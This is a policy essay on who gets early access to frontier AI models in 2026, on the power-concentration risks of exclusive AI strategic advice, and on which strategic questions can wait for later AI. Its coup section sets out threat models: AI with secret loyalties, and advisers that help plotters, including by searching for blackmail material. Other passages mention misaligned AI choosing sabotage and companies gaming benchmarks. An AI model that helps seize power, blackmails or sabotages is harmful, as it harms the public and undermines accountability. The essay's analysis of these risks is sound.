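This exclusion matters less once a general version has been released. In Anthropic's published test results, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only because of tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. On a test of scientific research by agents, for example, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3. A researcher studying trade policy or military alliances should therefore lose almost nothing by using Fable.

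Researchers who study cyber conflict or biological weapons may lose more, because Fable blocks work such as writing attack code and most biology research, and passes those requests to an older model. An analyst will probably get an answer about why a state might attack a port, but may not get a detailed technical answer about whether the attack would work. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing.

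### How long an early lead lasts

A lead can end when the developer releases the model to everyone or when another developer catches up. In the 2026 cases, the developer's own release often came first. About two months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. OpenAI expected the gap to last weeks for GPT-5.6 and days for GPT-6 Astra. The government's preview under the June order lasts at most 30 days.

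If the developer never releases the model, outsiders may have to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. That estimate predates the 2026 models discussed here, and an average over general abilities may not apply to a particular skill. RUSI notes that claims of a lag of months are widely cited but disputed, and it thinks closed models still have an advantage in the hardest kinds of cyber attack.

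Anthropic expected a longer lead for Mythos. In June 2026 it predicted that many other companies would have models of that class within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic had a reason to stress how soon this would happen, because it was urging defenders to hurry.

A three-month lead may not be long for strategic work. Even with AI, the ministry in the earlier example needs just over four weeks to make a decision, so a 30-day lead allows about one such decision and a three-month lead about three in a row. An organisation that lets AI make its decisions could do much more in the same time.

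The benefits of having a better model first can last after everyone else has a similar one. Project Glasswing's first members found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in about two months, and any they fixed will stay fixed. A company that used a private lead to sign long contracts for scarce processors would also keep those contracts after the lead ended.

Customers who get access later pay less. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens in April, while the more capable Mythos 5.2 cost $8 in November, a fall of 68 per cent. Output prices fell by the same proportion.

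The developer's lead is longer than any of these figures because it starts with internal use. When OpenAI published the manuscripts, its mathematics model had been producing results for at least several weeks, and outsiders still could not use it.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who got access, and when | Version, depth and purpose | Who decided, and on what basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's early access programme, December 2024 | Safety researchers, before release | Queries, for safety research only | OpenAI, which could end access without notice |
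| Internal use | The developer's staff, before anyone else | Any version, depth or purpose | The developer |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more in June | Queries, for defensive security | Anthropic |
| US testing agreements | A government testing centre, before release | Testing | Developers, by voluntary agreement |
| Executive order, 2 June | The US government, up to 30 days before wider release | Vetting for national security risks | The president set the terms, and developers choose whether to take part |
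| Export-control order, 12 to 30 June | No customers at first, then a few cyber defenders and infrastructure providers from 26 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, then Mythos 5 for the selected group | The Commerce Department, under export controls |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | Approved customers in the United States | Queries with safeguards on | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | A limited set of organisations, with paying users due within days | Cyber safeguards on for the public, full cyber capabilities for a few testers | OpenAI, under its own safety framework |
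| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | A restricted group at first | Early access to a new flagship model | Google |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Six METR employees | Access like an employee's but without the architecture, for risk assessment | Anthropic, following its own pledge, with a right to redact |
| Assessors at OpenAI, November | Four organisations | Internal resources as each project requires, for safety assessment | OpenAI, citing the White House accord |
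| Claude Mythos 5.2, November | Vetted cyber defenders and life scientists, while the public got Fable 5.2 | Fewer safeguards, for cybersecurity and the life sciences | Anthropic, through its verification programmes |

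## How widely access to AI strategic advice should be shared

An independent strategy institute usually gets the strongest models later than a small circle of companies and officials. This delay matters little if AI strategic advice is only slightly better than human advice. It would be a serious political problem if the advice became much better. The case for sharing it widely has three premises:

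1. Better strategic advice gives its holder a real advantage.
2. An advantage that only a few people have is hard to hold to account.
3. Developers can give wide access without spreading dangerous knowledge.

### How much of an advantage good advice gives

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a future danger they call "super-strategy". Some people gain power by playing opponents off against each other, exploiting loopholes, and getting other groups to unite around a plan that benefits the strategist. An AI adviser could work on this without a break, simulate thousands of strategies, predict how other important players will behave, and search huge amounts of data for material to blackmail them with. Even a temporary lead could have permanent effects. Whoever held it might buy land for power stations or secure rare minerals before others see their value, or shape regulations to keep competitors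 out.

No current system has shown this level of skill. Even the strongest models had mixed results in the tests described earlier.

Ozzie Gooen argues in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* that even much better analysis would change less than people expect. Conventional wisdom is often decent. When leaders get a major decision wrong, he thinks the cause is usually a conflict of interest or ideological stubbornness, and someone has often already recommended the right course without success. Many organisations also succeed because they have a monopoly or execute details well. Gooen suggests that improving a company's overall strategy by 20 per cent might raise its profits by only 0.5 per cent.

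These figures are guesses, and even a 0.5 per cent gain would be worth 10 million to a company that earns 2 billion a year, far more than a strategic study costs. RAND's bomber study is also a counterexample, since the problem there was poor analysis. But Gooen is probably right about most organisations. For example, a minister who wants to protect a factory in his constituency will keep it open even if an AI recommends closing it.

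The objection is much weaker for someone who wants personal power. A conflict of interest spoils a decision because the person deciding wants something other than what the organisation needs, but when someone is plotting to take over the organisation, the adviser is working on exactly what that person wants. Small improvements also matter more in a contest between closely matched rivals, such as an election. The first premise therefore holds best for ambitious people in close contests, which is a reason to worry about who gets access at all as well as about exclusive access.

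### Exclusive access and concentration of power

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if only a small group has superintelligent assistance, it may become difficult to keep that group accountable. Overseers have to understand what the group is doing. A parliamentary committee with two researchers can test a minister's claims when the ministry's analysts work at a similar speed, but it would struggle if the ministry could produce a hundred-page defence of any policy overnight.

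In the extreme case, exclusive access could help someone seize power. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three main risks: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI capabilities, including strategic planning. They point out that company executives or government officials could demand exclusive access on security grounds.

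Exclusive access to an AI adviser would help a plotter in two ways. First, the plotter could tell fewer people about the plan. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even dictators depend on supporters who can desert them. A plotter who needs lawyers and generals to work out a plan has to tell them about it, and any of them might refuse to help or tell others. Second, if nobody else has an equally good adviser, the plotter's opponents are less likely to anticipate the plan.

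Even with a good plan, a coup needs soldiers to occupy the ministries, and they can refuse. Exclusive strategic advice would therefore be most dangerous when combined with loyal AI systems that can replace the soldiers, or with technical skills such as hacking. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that models like Claude Mythos Preview make it easier for a small group to disrupt important infrastructure at a time it chooses.

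Forethought makes a more positive argument for wide access. If many people see similar analyses, it becomes harder for anyone to manipulate the public story or profit from information that others lack. Suppose a minister says that a new computing contract will protect hospitals, when it mostly benefits a party donor. The minister can dismiss one journalist who points this out, but that is much harder if every newspaper and opposition politician has reached the same conclusion and knows that the others have too.

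Wide access would spread wrong analyses as well as correct ones. If everyone relied on one model, it could give the whole country the same false accusation against a minister. Accountability therefore requires access to several different models, and also people who check the evidence, because different models can give the same wrong answer.

Users with equal access to a model could also get unequal advice. Forethought warns that if the tools keep improving with more computing power, richer users could outmanoeuvre everyone else. Extra copies of a model help more with finding options than with choosing between them, so a rich user's advantage would be greatest in searching for loopholes and openings, which is a large part of what MacAskill and Moorhouse fear.

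### A hard case for filtering

MacAskill and Moorhouse want wide access, except to particular dangerous knowledge such as how to design bioweapons. Developers already try to use filters to block such knowledge. These can work reasonably well because few people need to know how to make a virus more dangerous, and a filter can often detect the topic.

Strategic advice that helps in an ordinary dispute can also help one government coerce another. Suppose an official complains that a neighbouring country subsidises its steel, and asks an AI four questions. Which of the neighbour's exports depend most on our market? Which tariffs would hurt it most at the least cost to us? Which of its ministers would feel the pressure first? How would its allies respond? These are normal questions in a trade dispute, but the answers would be just as useful to a government that wanted to force the neighbour to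 give up a fishing ground.

A filter has little evidence to act on in this case, because the facts may all be public, the purpose is not clear from the request, and the official can lie about it. The official can also ask the four questions on different days from different accounts.

The developer could block all such requests, but this would also stop the neighbour from asking how to resist. It could instead answer the questions about tariffs and refuse to look for compromising material on the ministers. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest deciding in advance how models should treat such requests, and think it could help if models refused to assist extreme power-seeking even when it is legal. Such refusals would stop the worst requests, but in the steel case the developer's staff would still have to decide how much pressure one government may put on another.

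Another response is to make sure that the neighbour can get equally good advice. It could then learn which of its exports are exposed and start looking for other buyers. By comparison, the potential victims of a bioweapon gain much less from having the recipe. But if the neighbour sells 30 per cent of its exports to the larger country and buys only 3 per cent of the larger country's exports, it will still be the weaker side even with excellent advice.

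The third premise is therefore plausible for technical knowledge that a filter can detect, but false for strategic advice. Supporters of wide access need the weaker premise that sharing the advice does less harm than restricting it, even though some people will misuse it.

### The case for narrow access

The most obvious argument for narrow access is that misuse would increase with the number of users. Forethought accepts that its proposed tools could help people scheme at the expense of everyone else. Its best guess is that the tools would still do more good than harm, but it calls this a judgement call worth revisiting.

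Whether wide access to AI strategic advice is safer than exclusive access depends on how many organisations would attempt something terrible with it and how often they would succeed. Suppose ten organisations have exclusive access, each has a 1 per cent chance per year of making such an attempt, and half of all attempts succeed. The expected number of successes is 10 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.05 a year. If 10,000 organisations have access and each is just as likely to try, there will be about 100 attempts a year. Wide access is then safer only if fewer than 1 in 2,000 attempts succeed.

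Defences are unlikely to be that good against an engineered disease, but they could quite plausibly be that good against a seizure of power, because most organisations are in no position to take over a country and their targets would have good advice as well. If only a few organisations had access, they would probably include governments and AI companies, which start with far more power. The calculation therefore supports restricting access to dangerous technical skills more than to strategic advice.

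A second argument for restricting access is national advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss how a leading power, such as the United States and its allies, might build a strong lead in AI and use it to slow down during the most dangerous period. Selling every rival the same strategic adviser could shrink that lead. But the plan depends on the leader's restraint. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the leader could keep its lead by agreement if it credibly promised to share the benefits, though they admit that such a promise is very hard to make credible.

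The third argument against sharing access widely is the risk of theft. A think tank that only sends questions and reads answers never gets the weights, so this is mainly an argument against deep access. Rivals can still use a model's answers to train their own models, and a developer with millions of customers will find this harder to detect than one with fifty.

Finally, a delay gives defenders time to prepare. Developers have used this argument since 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages so that people had time to assess it. It could also apply to strategic advice. A tax authority, for example, could use a model to find and close tax loopholes before every accountant has access to the model. The argument justifies a head start for a body that can fix a specific problem, but it is less helpful in a trade dispute, where each side sees itself as the defender.

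Restricting the newest model also does little to limit the use of models that people already have. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model and its own software to automate most of a hacking operation against about thirty targets in late 2025.

### Security reasoning and open politics

In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, RUSI objects to how governments and companies decide who may use frontier models. It uses "securitisation" to mean treating an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group may handle it outside normal debate and oversight. RUSI accepts that frontier models raise real security questions and that there are reasonable arguments for giving different users different levels of access. But it argues that a few officials and companies now make these decisions on terms nobody else can see.

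Even a short security review gives the government an advantage over the public that recurs with every release. The June executive order allows at most 30 days for review. If a developer releases a new leading model every 90 days and the government takes the full 30 days each time, the government is ahead of the public for a third of the year. A month's delay does most users little harm, but RUSI asks whether 30 days is the minimum that a cyber review needs or simply the period that proved negotiable.

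A short review would address the complaint about delay, but not RUSI's main complaint, which is about accountability. However quickly officials finish, a company that disagrees with a classified threshold can't argue about it in public.

Secret rules can also weaken the national advantage they are meant to protect. According to RUSI, restrictions encourage other countries to build their own models or adopt open-weight ones. A group of British companies including BAE Systems has announced a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family.

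RUSI wants shared, published criteria for what triggers a review and who qualifies as a trusted partner. Because standards bodies are slow, it suggests agreeing on minimum disclosure rules first. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), some investors and executives similarly ask for rules instead of case-by-case decisions. But the startup founder Siméon Campos warns in the same article that AI companies could game the benchmarks that such rules rely on. A government could reduce this problem by publishing the criteria but keeping the exact test questions secret.

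### Whether competition settles the matter

Some people think the market will provide wide access without any policy. Several companies have enough computing power to train and run leading models, and none has stayed far ahead for long. If even one of them sells access to a nearly leading model, everyone can get good advice. Selling access also makes economic sense, because building a model takes different skills from using it well in, say, shipping or medicine. A developer that tried to run businesses in every industry would probably manage many of them badly.

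Sceptics reply that access to a model is of little use without the computing power to run it. A developer whose models could speed up its own research might keep most of its processors for that purpose and sell access to the rest. An outside institute could then use the same model as the developer's staff, but run only ten copies while the staff run a hundred thousand.

They also doubt that even one company would keep selling. All the leading developers might decide to stop at about the same time, once their models became good enough at cyberattacks to bring lawsuits and political pressure. And if a model could run a profitable business with little help, its developer might earn more by starting and owning such businesses than by selling access. Or it might sell only to large, vetted customers at very high prices.

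The two sides also disagree about how much a short lag matters. At the current pace, a company 90 days behind has a slightly worse model. If AI progressed ten times faster, a 90-day lag would equal about two and a half years of progress at today's pace. GPT-4 came out about four years after GPT-2, whose text often became incoherent. At roughly 16 times the present pace, the same amount of progress would take 90 days.

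MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy model of how a fixed lead can grow. They apply it to whole economies, but the mathematics is the same for any quantity that grows in this way. Suppose the leader and the follower are on the same growth curve, exp(t<sup>n</sup>), and the leader is c years ahead. The ratio between them at time t is:

exp((t + c)<sup>n</sup> − t<sup>n</sup>)

With ordinary exponential growth (n = 1), a one-year lead always makes the leader about 2.7 times as large as the follower. If growth keeps speeding up (n = 2), the leader is about 20 times as large after one year and about 150 times as large after two, even though the follower is still only a year behind.

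The evidence so far supports the optimists. In most of the 2026 cases, developers released a public version within months, and the price of Mythos models fell sharply. But these releases all happened before anyone had fully automated AI research, which is when the sceptics expect the market to fail. Competition is a good reason not to force developers to share every model today, but it does little to show that they will still be selling their best models in five years.

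### Proposals for sharing access

Wide access to AI strategic advice can mean access for many individuals or for many institutions that check one another. Giving access to institutions costs much less and carries less risk of misuse.

| Proposal | What it would achieve | What it would leave unsolved | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for legislatures, courts, auditors and opposition parties | Overseers could match the analysis of the people they oversee | Citizens and small organisations would get nothing directly | Developers, or a legislature that compels them |
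| Public computing | Auditors and universities could run many copies | Closed models would still need the developer's permission | A legislature, to pay for it |
| A monthly allowance for every citizen | Everyone could get basic advice | Rich users could still buy far more | Congress, the Treasury and model providers |
| Equal release dates | No customer would get a head start | Developers would still use their models first, and cyber defenders would lose their lead | All the leading developers, or their governments |
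| Non-discrimination rules | Developers could not cut off or slow down customers that compete with them | Models that a developer sells to nobody | Congress, state legislatures or European lawmakers |
| Legal checks on government restrictions | Companies could challenge an order in court | Restrictions that a developer chooses itself | Congress |
| Congressional approval of government AI use | The executive could not use AI in the most sensitive areas on its own authority | Private companies' use of AI | Congress |

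*To Avoid a Tokenocracy, Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes the citizens' allowance. In its example, the owner of a taqueria in Texas has a free chatbot that stops after five exchanges, while her landlord's lawyer, her insurer and her largest competitor all use better AI against her. Under the proposal, she could spend a monthly allocation of tokens on any certified model, and a levy on large AI developers might pay for it. Giving $10 a month to each of roughly 260 million American adults would cost about $31 billion a year. Ten dollars would help her with a lease or an insurance claim, but it would cover only half of the $20 research run in the earlier cost example.

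*AI Neutrality* (2026), a report published by Vanderbilt University, and Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* both propose non-discrimination rules for AI model providers. They compare AI models to earlier infrastructure such as railways and telephone networks, whose operators had to serve customers without discrimination. Under these proposals, model providers could not discriminate between customers on price, speed or quality. This would protect a consultancy whose AI supplier also sold strategic advice.

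The last two rows concern the government's own power. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly congressional overrides whenever the government tries to restrict a model. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress list sensitive uses and prohibit them by default. The president would have to submit a detailed plan for each system, including its safeguards and permitted uses, and win approval before using it. The list could include strategic planning for domestic emergencies, where exclusive advice would be especially dangerous.

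Early access for institutions that check one another looks like the best value. Giving 50 of them $1 million of computing each would cost $50 million a year, less than 0.2% of the citizens' allowance. Developers could vet them as they now vet cyber defenders. Early access for these institutions would also address the second premise most directly, because a committee could use the same model as the ministry to look for weaknesses in the ministry's plan.

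Wider access would need its own safeguards. An opposition party's questions reveal its strategy, and the party might reasonably refuse to send them to a company that depends on the government for contracts. Formal permission to use the systems may also not be enough. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse observed that American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best publicly available models. They recommend revising the security rules, making confidentiality agreements with developers and training staff early.

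The parties would most easily agree to such a scheme well before an election, when neither knows which will be in opposition. Once one party controls the government and has the better adviser, it has much less reason to share.

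## Whether strategic questions should be left for later AI systems

An institute that can't get the strongest model this year could set its hardest questions aside until it can. Deferral means leaving a question unanswered, expecting later AI systems to answer it better or more cheaply. Lizka Vaintrob, Rose Hadshar and Owen Cotton-Barratt made a detailed case for deferral in *Which questions can't we punt*, published in February 2026. They write about AI strategy, the study of how society should handle the arrival of very advanced AI, but much of their argument applies to any strategic question with a distant deadline.

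### The argument for waiting

AI strategy has more open questions than researchers have time to study, so working on one means neglecting others. This premise is hard to dispute if only dozens of people work on them full time.

Vaintrob and colleagues then predict that the shortage will end, because AI will greatly raise strategic research capacity and more people will start paying attention. For concreteness, they count the "early period" as lasting until a month or two after capacity reaches 100 times today's level, which allows time for the new capacity to produce results. They guess that this will be in about five years, with a range of perhaps 1.5 to 15, and describe the estimate as eyeballed.

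A hundredfold rise is hard to reach if capacity means research of a given quality. The institute in the earlier example, which finishes 40 sound studies a year, would have to finish 4,000 and be able to tell which studies were sound. But the rise could be quick once it starts. At the 25-fold annual growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse project, AI research effort would grow from matching that of all human researchers to 100 times as much in about 17 months. At 5-fold annual growth, it would take just under three years. Those rates are for research in general, and AI may learn strategic judgement later than other skills.

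Vaintrob and colleagues conclude that research done today could be worth orders of magnitude less than it seems, unless it informs a decision made before the hundredfold rise or makes the AI help arrive sooner or work better. They therefore think researchers should concentrate on decisions people will face in the early period. They would assume that later problems can wait unless someone gives a specific reason to start on one now. They would still do a brief first analysis of many postponed questions, in case they have misjudged what can wait.

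They also doubt that researchers can work backwards from the distant future to what to do now. That would mean reasoning about a world very different from ours, and through several eras that each have a vast number of options. They would instead look only somewhat past the early period, to learn what position people should want to be in when it ends.

### Which questions stay and which wait

Vaintrob and colleagues think five groups of questions should not be left for later AI systems. The first four concern how the early period will unfold, what dangers it will bring, which conditions at its end would help later, and what people can influence during it, such as which uses of AI to develop first. They also include questions about basic concepts, such as what kind of thing an AI system is, because AI may be slow to devise new concepts.

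Most topics contain some questions that can wait and others that can't.

| Topic | What they would postpone | What they would consider now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for managing weaker AI systems |
| AI safety | Plans that assume superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's | Risks from power-seeking AI before superintelligence |
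| Coups | Direct defences against coups that only very strong AI makes possible | Near-term coups and other ways to concentrate power |
| Space | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | Concepts and coalitions that might help later |
| Deals with AI systems | What goals would lead a misaligned AI to take a deal over sabotage | Whether AI systems able to make deals will exist when people want to make them |
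| AI welfare | How exactly companies should respond to an AI's reports about itself | Which early decisions would be hard to reverse |

Whether a question can be left for later depends more on when the decision is due than on how important the topic is. The mid-sized country's ministers have to choose a reserve system this year, so that study can't wait. How to tax an economy in which AI does most of the work may be a much more important question, but if the answer won't affect any decision for 15 years, the ministry can spend a week on it now and leave the rest for later AI systems.

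An organisation still has a practical reason to do some work on the questions it postpones. If it has never produced a good study of a subject, it will struggle to tell an AI what a good one looks like.

### How large the discount should be

Ord replied that the argument holds if people know which questions AI will cover in time, but they usually don't. He considers a question where AI has a 50 per cent chance of doing over 100 times as much work before anyone needs the answer, and a 50 per cent chance of adding almost nothing.

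If AI swamps today's work, that work keeps less than 1 per cent of its value. If the chance of this is p, the expected value of the work, as a share of what it would be worth without any AI help, is at most about:

(1 − p) + 0.01p

At p = 0.5 this is 0.505, so the value roughly halves. At p = 0.9 it is 0.109, so the value falls to about a tenth. Halving often wouldn't change anyone's plans, because the best project on a late question may be more than twice as good as the best one on an early question. Ord therefore treats timing as an important factor in choosing what to study, but doesn't rule out late questions altogether.

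He then asks how a field should divide its effort among questions, assuming logarithmic returns. If the field spends x researcher-years on a question of importance w, the total value is w ln x, and one more year adds w ÷ x. If there is a chance p that AI swamps the work, the expected gain from another year falls to about (1 − p)w ÷ x. The field does best when the last year spent on each question adds the same amount, which makes x proportional to (1 − p)w. A question with a 50 per cent chance of being swamped should therefore get half as much work as an equally important one with no chance of it, and a question with a 90 per cent chance should get a tenth, so the best split of 16 researcher-years among the three is 10, 5 and 1.

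This is still a large share for late questions, and Ord thinks it is more than the minimal hedge that Vaintrob and colleagues suggest. He notes that he has assumed AI adds either almost nothing or an overwhelming amount, and he isn't sure how best to relax that assumption. One way is to apply the same logarithmic formula to intermediate cases. If AI doubles the total work on a question, a year of work today keeps half its value. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of no AI work, a 20 per cent chance that AI work equals today's effort and a 50 per cent chance that it is 100 times as large. Today's work then keeps 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.005, or about 40 per cent, of its value. Treating all AI help as overwhelming would give 30 per cent.

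### Which futures people can affect

Cotton-Barratt accepted Ord's mathematics but questioned simply applying a discount. Work on a late question is useful mainly in futures where AI help doesn't arrive in time, so a researcher should ask how much people can achieve in those futures. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes a similar distinction about when very advanced AI will arrive, separating the probability of a scenario from "leverage", the expected impact of a strategy if that scenario happens.

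High leverage on a late question can easily outweigh the discount for possible AI help. Suppose a year of work on an early question is worth 1 unit on average, and there is a 50 per cent chance that AI help will arrive and make current work on a late question worthless. If a year on the late question is worth 3 units without that help, it is worth 1.5 on average and should take priority. If it is worth only a third of a unit without help, the average is about 0.17, and the late question should wait.

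Cotton-Barratt thinks futures without timely AI help look significantly worse, but this doesn't show whether people have more or less influence over them, and he is unsure which is true. He adds that people could also have influence by making AI help arrive in futures where it otherwise would not. Ord agrees that this could be very important.

The point about leverage also implies that researchers writing about a late question should assume that AI help has failed, since otherwise few people will need their study. For example, a plan for dividing resources in space would be a poor hedge against a shortage of AI advice if it relied on excellent AI mediators.

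The two also disagree about how often anyone can be over 90 per cent confident that AI will cover a question in time. Ord thinks this is possible for only a few questions, because outsiders may lack access to the tools, the answer may be needed early so that people can get used to it, and AI may become superb at engineering well before it is good at conceptual work. Cotton-Barratt is more optimistic because he thinks tools for strategic analysis are such an obvious thing to build that they will probably be in use before the most radical changes. He argues that people before the industrial revolution could similarly have made a reasonable prediction that humanity would have much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon.

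The Moon analogy works because a rocket needs an industrial economy, which also supports many more researchers. Dividing up galaxies is similar, since it probably requires technology far beyond the point where AI can do strategic research. A coup or an engineered disease doesn't require such technology. Confidence above 90 per cent therefore seems reasonable only when the problem can't arise without the progress that would also supply the help, and even then Ord's worry about uneven abilities still applies.

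### When waiting fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people need to do more than align superintelligence, meaning make it do what they intend, and then leave every other problem to it. They identify several conditions under which that plan would fail.

Some challenges will arrive before later AI systems can help with them. The invented country could lose access to its foreign model next spring, and a study done in 2031, however good, would come too late to help its hospitals through that loss.

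Opportunities to act can also pass. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss how a country with a temporary technological lead might seize resources in space and turn them into lasting dominance. Russia did something similar on land, expanding its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better military technology, and it still holds much of that land. If international law clearly prohibited seizing resources in space this way, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. Once the leader is too strong to stop, better legal advice will come too late. Early precedents can also close off options if later governments treat the first arrangement as normal.

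Time lags are another reason to start early. In a discussion of long-horizon research, the user avturchin gave the example of research on ageing, much of which consists of measuring slow changes in people over many years. A later AI could analyse those measurements in an afternoon, but only if someone had started collecting them long before. Similarly, a government that wants thirty years of records on which of its strategies worked has to start keeping them thirty years before it needs them.

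Even for ordinary projects, waiting doesn't always produce an answer sooner. *You should delay engineering-heavy research*, an essay written around the start of 2025, borrows a calculation from space travel. A probe launched towards Alpha Centauri in 2040 may overtake one launched in 2025, because engines will have improved. The essay suggests assuming that the coding time for a research project halves every year. If a project would take T years now, and its speed is fixed on the day it starts, starting after s years means finishing after:

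s + T ÷ 2<sup>s</sup>

For a four-year project, the best delay is about 1.5 years, and the project finishes after 2.9 years instead of 4. A project that takes less than about 1.4 years finishes soonest if it starts immediately. Most strategic studies are shorter than that, so the usual benefit of waiting is a cheaper or better answer. The assumed halving applies to code, and the essay notes that softer skills, such as coming up with ideas, have improved more slowly.

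Some agreements are possible only before anyone knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this uncertainty the veil of ignorance, and they say that agreements to share power after very advanced AI arrives are among the solutions people can't leave until later. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of getting 95 per cent of the resources in space, with the other getting 5 per cent. An equal split gives each the same average share without the risk, so both may agree to it. Once one country is clearly ahead, it would have to give up 45 percentage points to sign.

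MacAskill and Moorhouse want an early start on the legal framework for property claims in space, which partly conflicts with the view of Vaintrob and colleagues, who would postpone most work on space. The disagreement would be smaller if countries agreed now that nobody may claim more than some share of space, and left later AI systems to work out how to measure the shares and settle disputes. But a vague promise is easier for whoever comes out ahead to reinterpret, so people probably need to work out at least the enforcement rules early.

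### Access as a premise

Vaintrob and colleagues write about the time when "our" strategic research capacity has grown a hundredfold. If most of that growth happens on one company's servers, total capacity may reach that level while a ministry or an independent institute can do little more than before. The argument for deferral therefore depends on the added capacity reaching the people who need it.

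The chance that AI help arrives is the product of three probabilities:

- that a capable and trustworthy system exists before the decision
- that those who need it may use it, if it exists
- that they do use it, if they may

With illustrative values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the product is about 0.5. Someone who considered only whether a capable system would exist would use 0.9 in Ord's calculation and cut today's work on the question to a tenth. Someone who also considered access and use would cut it only to about half, so the right amount of work is about five times as large. For three equal factors to give an overall chance of 90 per cent, each would have to be about 97 per cent.

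Whether a question is safe to postpone may depend on the organisation. The chance of a capable system is 0.9 throughout the table.

| Who needs the answer (all figures illustrative) | May use the system | Does use it | Help arrives | Value that work today keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI developer's own strategy staff | 1.0 | 0.9 | 81% | About 20% |
| An independent institute | 0.7 | 0.8 | 50% | About 50% |
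| A ministry with slow security rules | 0.7 | 0.4 | 25% | About 75% |

People at AI companies may therefore find the case for deferral more convincing than people elsewhere should. The institute could still benefit if a developer studied its question and published the answer, but it can't count on this.

The second factor must be the chance of access if a capable system exists. Today's access terms could be a poor guide to that chance, because developers may have stronger reasons to restrict such a system or keep it for their own work.

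People may also fail to use the advice available to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that society could ignore important new ideas because of institutional inertia, vested interests or a general distrust of arguments made by AI. Leaders may have too little time to absorb the advice. They note that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if events had moved ten times as fast, and quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, as believing that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

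All three factors are partly under human control. MacAskill and Moorhouse list getting AI help sooner, improving it and changing who has access to it as ways to make deferral work better. For the institute, raising the chance of access from 0.7 to 0.9 would raise the overall chance from 50 to 65 per cent, and would help with every question it had postponed. The institute can't leave the problem of access to later AI systems, because it needs access before they can help. Vaintrob and colleagues can accept this, since they exempt work that speeds up or improves AI help.

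### Unfinished research as guidance

Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that unfinished research can still be valuable once AI takes over a question, because people can give it to later AI researchers as a starting point. The calculations so far have treated today's research as nearly worthless at that stage. His examples are decision theory and agent foundations, the theory of how ideal agents would reason and act. Human researchers might need decades to make these practical. But the better people understand a line of research, the better they can direct an AI to continue it, and the less they have to rely on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue.

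Ord's numbers change if early work is valuable as a guide to the later AI effort. Suppose this guidance means early work keeps 10 per cent of its value when AI swamps it, instead of 1 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance of being swamped, its expected value is then 19 per cent of the original (0.1 + 0.09), compared with 11 per cent before.

How much early work helps later AI systems depends largely on what the researchers leave behind. In a reply to Vladimir_Nesov, the user Mis-Understandings suggests that the most valuable things are a way to verify an approach and information about whether it will work. A ministry, for example, might leave a list of the facts that would change its strategy and a record of the options it rejected and why. A hundred pages of unfinished prose would help much less, since drafting will be the easiest part for later systems.

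Nikola Jurkovic points out that somebody also has to run the AI on the unfinished project. If an AI company's leaders don't respect the research, their agents will probably never pick it up, so its authors need credibility and a clear account of why it matters. Another commenter, johnswentworth, replies that outsiders could run the project themselves as long as one leading company keeps selling access, so they should practise directing automated researchers instead of trying to persuade company executives. Both plans require that the authors, or someone who shares their interest, have access to the AI.

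Charbel-Raphaël raises a stronger objection. He accepts that half a paper is better than none, but thinks short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful, because the same hours could go into work with immediate uses. He adds that a mistaken research programme could entrench bad ideas in the systems that inherit it, and that researchers have an obvious motive to believe their favourite subject will stay useful. These are good reasons to demand more from a long-term project, but if returns to effort are logarithmic, a tenfold drop in usefulness would still justify a tenth of the original effort.

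Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once these are aligned, coherent and well tested. He wants systems whose values change as they reflect. Handing off decisions goes well beyond deferral, which can leave the final decision with people.

*What would adults in the room know about AI risk?* separates the questions that AI can answer well and safely from those that humans ought to answer on principle, and its author worries about mistakes in both directions. A ministry could reasonably wait for a later system to calculate how the effects of a cut-off would spread through the economy. But ministers should decide how much risk patients should bear to save taxpayers money, even if a better model will be available in five years.
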